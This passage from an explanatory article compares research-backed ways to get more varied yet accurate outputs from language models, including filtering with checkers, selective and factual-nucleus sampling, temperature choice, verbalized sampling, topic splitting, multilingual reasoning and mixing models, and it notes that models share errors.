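Training data needs a different test, because its value depends on how well a model performs after training on it. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models turn structured car searches into ordinary queries, using nine versions of a prompt. For each version, they trained a small model to recover the search fields from a query, then tested it on 1,214 queries from people.

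They also examined the artificial test queries that every trained model got wrong. A panel of three language models judged whether each one matched the original search. The most common fault was leaving out part of the search. A rarer one was reversing a condition, such as turning a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". These are the results for four of the prompts:

| What the prompt varied | Trained model's score (out of 100) | Mismatches among the hard queries |
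|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.0 | 32% |
| Personality of the writer | 78.0 | 28% |
| Personality and adjectives | 79.4 | 37% |
| Personality, adjectives and sentence form | 79.6 | 42% |

Standard measures of varied wording did not predict the trained model's score. The prompt that varied only sentence form was among the four most varied, but its score of 76.9 was the second lowest of the nine. The two highest-scoring prompts are statistically tied, but the one without sentence form had a lower share of mismatches, which is a reason to prefer it.

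Ventirozos and colleagues recommend varying only personality by default, which loses 1.6 points but produces fewer mismatches. The evidence on mismatches is limited because the mismatch shares cover only the hardest tenth of queries. In a sample of 100, one of the researchers agreed with only 60% of the mismatches the panel reported.

The following table gives a rule for each of four uses and applies it to K1 to K5.

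| Use | Cost of a false output | How to choose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts published without review | High, because readers see every error | Set an accuracy floor from the number of errors the job can tolerate, then take the highest distinct correct count | K1 if the limit is one error per list, K2 if it is three |
| Brainstorming with review | The time to reject it, plus the harm from errors the reviewer misses | Subtract the cost of false outputs from the distinct correct count | K3 if the reviewer misses almost nothing, otherwise K2 |
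| Training data | Its effect on the trained model | Train a small model on a batch from each leading configuration, compare the results, and break ties by accuracy | Test K2 and K3 |
| Sampling with a reliable automatic checker | The price of generating and checking it | Take the most distinct correct outputs for the money, tested at the number of outputs the job needs | K3, or K2 if it is cheaper |

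## Getting more distinct true outputs when no configuration is good enough

Sometimes even the best configuration produces too many repeats or errors. A user can then filter the outputs, reduce randomness only at risky points in the text, or vary something other than the temperature. Some of these methods require setting the temperature, which many newer models don't allow. Several studies also measured variety without checking whether the outputs were true.

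| Method | Works if the temperature is fixed? | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generate many, check, remove repeats | Yes | Depends on the checker |
| Selective and factual-nucleus sampling | No | Mathematics; names checked against Wikipedia |
| Several temperatures | No | Code, mathematics, multiple choice |
| One list, with or without probabilities | Yes | Simple questions with many right answers |
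| A separate request for each part of the topic | Yes | Not tested on true statements |
| Reasoning in several languages | Only by translating the prompt | None, only general quality |
| Several models | Yes | Multiple-choice questions |

### Generate many, check them, then remove repeats

In the earlier example, the careful configuration, K1, produced 29 true statements out of 30 (97%), and the most varied, K4, produced 16 (53%). K4 is a poor choice unless the user has a checker, in which case they can run K4 several times, discard the false statements and keep one statement of each remaining fact.

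Suppose K1 draws its true statements evenly from 12 facts and K4 from 60. If n true statements come from F facts, the average number of different facts is

`F × (1 − (1 − 1/F)^n)`

For one list, this gives 11 facts for K1 and 14 for K4, as before. The last two columns of the next table assume that the checker passes every true statement and 10% of false ones, and that K4's false statements all differ.

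| Lists | Facts from K1 | Facts from K4 | False statements left in K4's list | Share of K4's final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 1.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 11.9 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 10% |
| 4 | 12.0 | 39.5 | 5.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 12.0 | 55.9 | 14 | 20% |

K1 produces almost nothing new after the first list, while four lists from K4 give more than three times as many facts. At the earlier price of $0.009 per list, the four lists cost less than four cents. Checking all 120 statements by hand, at ten seconds each, would take 20 minutes.

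The checker passes some false statements, which limits how many lists are worth including. Each new list adds fewer facts than the one before, but still adds 1.4 false statements. If one false statement does as much harm as four facts do good, a list has to add more than 5.6 facts to be worth including. The fourth list adds 6.3 and the fifth only 4.8, so the fifth is not worth including. If the checker passed only 5% of false statements, about seven lists would be worth including, and they would give 51 facts.

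Removing repeated true statements also raises the proportion of false statements among those that remain. After four lists, it raises the proportion from 8% to 12% of the statements that pass the checker.

### Less randomness where a wrong token is costly

Selective sampling, the method from *Control the Temperature*, decodes greedily at sensitive positions and samples at a high temperature everywhere else. Troshin and colleagues define the sampling risk after a piece of text x as

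`risk(x) = R(x) − Σ_v p(v) × R(x + v)`

R(x) is 1 if greedy decoding from x reaches the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the average result when the model draws one random token v and then continues greedily. In one math problem, the greedy token gave the price of some cleats as 20, which led to the right total of 115. Drawing "30" instead led to a wrong total of 105.

After "Company A sells most in Store", only "2" is true, so with the earlier probabilities the risk at T = 1 is 0.30. After "Company B outsells Company A in Store", both "1" and "3" are true, so the risk can be low even if the model gives them equal probabilities. A method that looks only at how spread out the probabilities are can't tell these cases apart. The training has three steps, and the fourth is the sampling itself:

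1. Collect problems with checkable answers that the model solves by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in those solutions, try several of the most probable next tokens, finish each version greedily and check the answer.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise risky positions from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each token.
4. During generation, decode greedily wherever the classifier predicts a high risk, and sample elsewhere.

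Troshin and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the gain on GSM8K, the area under the curve of accuracy against diversity rose from 0.40 with min-p to 0.47 with their method on a variant of GSM8K, and from 0.25 to 0.30 on a set of harder problems. The method made little difference at temperatures up to 0.5. The classifier needed only about 500 training problems, and one trained on the harder problems also helped on the GSM8K variant. However, each model needs its own classifier.

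The main diversity measure counted different word sequences among correct answers, so the gain may be mostly in wording. The method also needs access to the hidden states, so in practice it needs an open-weight model. A script could label the risky positions for the sales job by checking statements about many invented tables, though nobody seems to have tried this.

A simpler forerunner needs no classifier. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, reasoned that almost anything can begin a true sentence, but fewer words can finish it truthfully. Their factual-nucleus sampling therefore tightens the top-p cutoff as each sentence goes on:

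`p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))`

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a lower limit. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the cutoff is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth on. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts.

The model tested was a base model with 1.3 billion parameters. An error here is a name, date or other named item that doesn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

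| Decoding | Errors | Distinct four-word sequences | Text stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

At the same level of diversity, factual-nucleus sampling made fewer errors than ordinary top-p with a lower cutoff. But these results come from a small 2022 model with high error rates, and modern assistants may respond differently. The method also depends on word order, because its cutoff is loosest at the start of a sentence. In "165 units is Company A's total", the error-prone number comes first.

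Users who can set the temperature but can't change the decoding rule can split the work into two calls. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes using the first call to write a plan at a temperature of 1.2 and the second to turn it into a full response at the default temperature. For the sales table, the plan could be a label such as "gap in Store 3". The first, more random call would then choose which fact to report, and the second would calculate it.

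### Several temperatures

A user can also run some calls at a low temperature and others at a high one. Researchers often judge such a mix by pass@K, the earlier measure of whether at least one of K attempts is right. If attempt i is right with probability P_i, then

`pass@K = 1 − (1 − P_1) × (1 − P_2) × … × (1 − P_K)`

Twenty attempts with a 10% chance each give a pass@20 of 88%. The measure assumes that a checker can pick out the right attempt.

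The same formula applies to the sales job if P_i is the chance that the output of call i includes a particular fact. Pass@K is then the chance that the fact appears at least once in K separate calls, and adding up these chances for all the facts gives the average number of distinct correct facts from those calls.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, which differed from question to question. The best possible mix of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose one temperature to suit K.

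One reason is that splitting the attempts between two temperatures wastes half of them for each question. Suppose two questions need different temperatures, and each has a 10% chance of success per attempt at its own best temperature and no chance at the other's. Ten attempts at each temperature give each question a 65% chance of being solved. Twenty attempts at a temperature in between give each a 71% chance if the success rate there is 6% per attempt, but only 56% if it is 4%. Splitting is better roughly when the success rate at the in-between temperature is less than half the rate at the best temperature.

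The other reason is that the choice of temperature makes little difference on most questions. With twenty attempts, a model almost always solves a question it gets right half the time, and almost never solves one it gets right once in ten thousand attempts. Temperature matters only for questions of intermediate difficulty, and the best temperatures for those largely overlap. Orly and colleagues also found that a temperature tuned on an easier or harder mix of questions usually still worked well.

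It therefore makes sense to tune a single temperature at the number of calls the job will need. Spreading the calls evenly over a range of temperatures did only slightly worse, so it is a reasonable choice when tuning isn't practical. The study measured how many questions the models solved, not how many different right answers they gave, so it doesn't show whether the sales facts produced at different temperatures overlap in the same way.

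### Ask for a list, or for answers with probabilities

Raising the temperature may not be enough to stop separate calls from returning the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases, the top option's logit (its score before softmax) was more than 14 above the next option's. Even at a temperature of 2, that makes the top option over a thousand times as likely as the next (e^(14/2) ≈ 1,100).

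*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this sameness to the people whose ratings guide preference training. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal scores for correctness, raters tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. According to the paper's model of training, when answers are equally good, this bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power γ above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. With γ = 2, three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2% likely.

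Their remedy is to change what counts as a typical response. The typical response to a request for one joke is the most familiar joke, but the typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a range. A verbalized sampling prompt asks for several answers at once, each with its probability:

> Write five true statements about these figures, each with the probability that you would give it as an answer. Sample at random from all the statements you could make.

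To get less common answers, the prompt can ask for ones with a probability below 10%. The method needs no special access, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on hosted models and reasoning models as well as open-weight ones. People rated the variety of pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per call | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
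| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For poems and stories, most of it came from the probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also measured accuracy on 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. Verbalized sampling produced more of the right answers than the other prompts did, and nearly all the generated answers were right with every method. These questions need no reasoning, so the result doesn't show that accuracy would hold for statements that require arithmetic.

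Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding probabilities to a request for as many answers as possible. The table shows the variety and quality score for 50 answers as a share of the highest possible score.

| Model and questions | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fixed set of right answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, fixed set of right answers | 89.8% | 84.3% |
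| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% |

List length may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues requested only 5 answers per call for creative writing and 20 for the factual questions. A plain list is the simpler default, and asking for probabilities is worth testing if the answers remain repetitive. The stated probabilities describe how likely the model is to give an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right, so they shouldn't be used to check for truth.

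Long lists lower the quality of answers. For a model picked at random, Liu and colleagues got about 14 different answers out of 50 from separate calls and 28 from lists, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. Quality also fell towards the end of each list. Asking for several shorter lists in one conversation avoids very long outputs while keeping the earlier answers in the model's context. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, repeatedly asking for more answers with probabilities produced the largest number of correct answers.

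Users with access to a model's weights can combine these prompts with changes to the model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores selected layers of a post-trained model to recover some of its lost variety. On open-ended questions, the modified model gave more varied answers than the unmodified one while keeping precision high, even when both used verbalized sampling.

### Divide the topic into parts

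A list can still leave out whole kinds of statement. Giving each call its own part of the topic prevents this, and calls can't repeat one another if the parts don't overlap. Shahgir and colleagues got nearly twice as many different questions about railway regulations from a similar number of calls when they assigned topics. Those outputs were questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether statements would stay true.

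The sales table divides easily:

| Part | Facts |
|---|---|
| Which of two stores sells more for the same company | 6 |
| Which company sells more in the same store | 3 |
| Which figure is larger, for different companies in different stores | 6 |
| Totals for each company, each store and the whole table | 6 |

Four calls can cover these 21 facts, leaving nine to find among gaps, rankings and other patterns. Each call should ask for no more facts than its part contains, since a model that runs out of true statements may repeat itself or invent false ones. When the number of facts is known, a script can also report which ones are missing, so the next call can ask for only those.

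This works less well when nobody knows what the parts are. The model can propose them, but its proposals may have the same gaps as its lists.

### Reason in several languages

Reasoning models usually reason in English when the question is in English. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) had them reason in other languages but answer in English. They started the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language. After the reasoning, they added a sentence in English stating that the answer would be in English.

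Researchers compared 15 outputs for which the model reasoned in English with 15 for which it reasoned in 15 different languages, all at a temperature of 0.6. Mixing languages raised Qwen3-8B's average number of different answers to NoveltyBench questions from 4.3 to 6.6. Across four models, it raised the share of answers that differed by 12 to 15 percentage points on NoveltyBench and by 4 to 10 on another benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, mixed languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as English at 2.0, a temperature at which many models produce gibberish.

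Some single languages did nearly as well as the mix, or slightly better. Hebrew gave some of the most varied outputs, while Chinese and Malay often added little variety. With a mix, the user doesn't need to find the best language for each model, and dropping any one language reduced variety by only 2.7% on average.

Xu and Zhang did not measure factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs for overall quality and for following instructions, and reasoning in another language lowered the average score by 1 to 2 points out of 100. One model lost almost 7 points in Hebrew. A general score could miss a wrong total, and models don't reason equally well in every language, so the sales statements would still need the same check for truth.

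The method requires control over how the reasoning begins, which hosted models may not allow. Translating the prompt is an alternative that works with any model. One test measured how many countries' customs Qwen3-8B covered in its answers to cultural questions. Translated prompts scored 76.1 out of 100, nearly as high as mixed reasoning (76.7), while English scored 67.9. On questions about values, translated prompts scored 52.0, further behind mixed reasoning (59.0) but still above English (40.0).

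### Mix models

Models can differ in which facts they output most often, so merging their lists may add some that one model repeatedly omits, but the gain depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues took half of the answers from a second model, the share of right answers found rose only slightly, from 96.9% to 97.1%, on questions with a short list of right answers. Their combined score for variety and quality rose from 23.8% to 25.6% on prompts from real users but fell from 47.0% to 45.6% on a set of hand-picked prompts.

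Choosing a model for each prompt worked somewhat better. Liu and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to predict which of 18 models would give the best set of answers. It scored 26.3% on the user prompts, well below the 33.0% that perfect choices would have scored. It also made generation two to three times slower, because it often picked larger models.

Mixing models is less useful for removing errors, because models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models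 from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of truth than it seems. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, miss the same 20%, and give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they miss. They then agree on 92% of all questions, and 13% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

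A majority vote has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a right answer that some model had given.

The same problem affects a model used as the checker. When Kim and colleagues marked other models' answers against those of one model, weaker models appeared more accurate than they were, especially those from the same company as that model, because shared mistakes counted as correct. For the sales job, a script that compares each statement with the table avoids this problem. Where no such script is possible, it is better to use a checker from a different company than the model that wrote the statements, but people still need to check a sample of the statements it passes.
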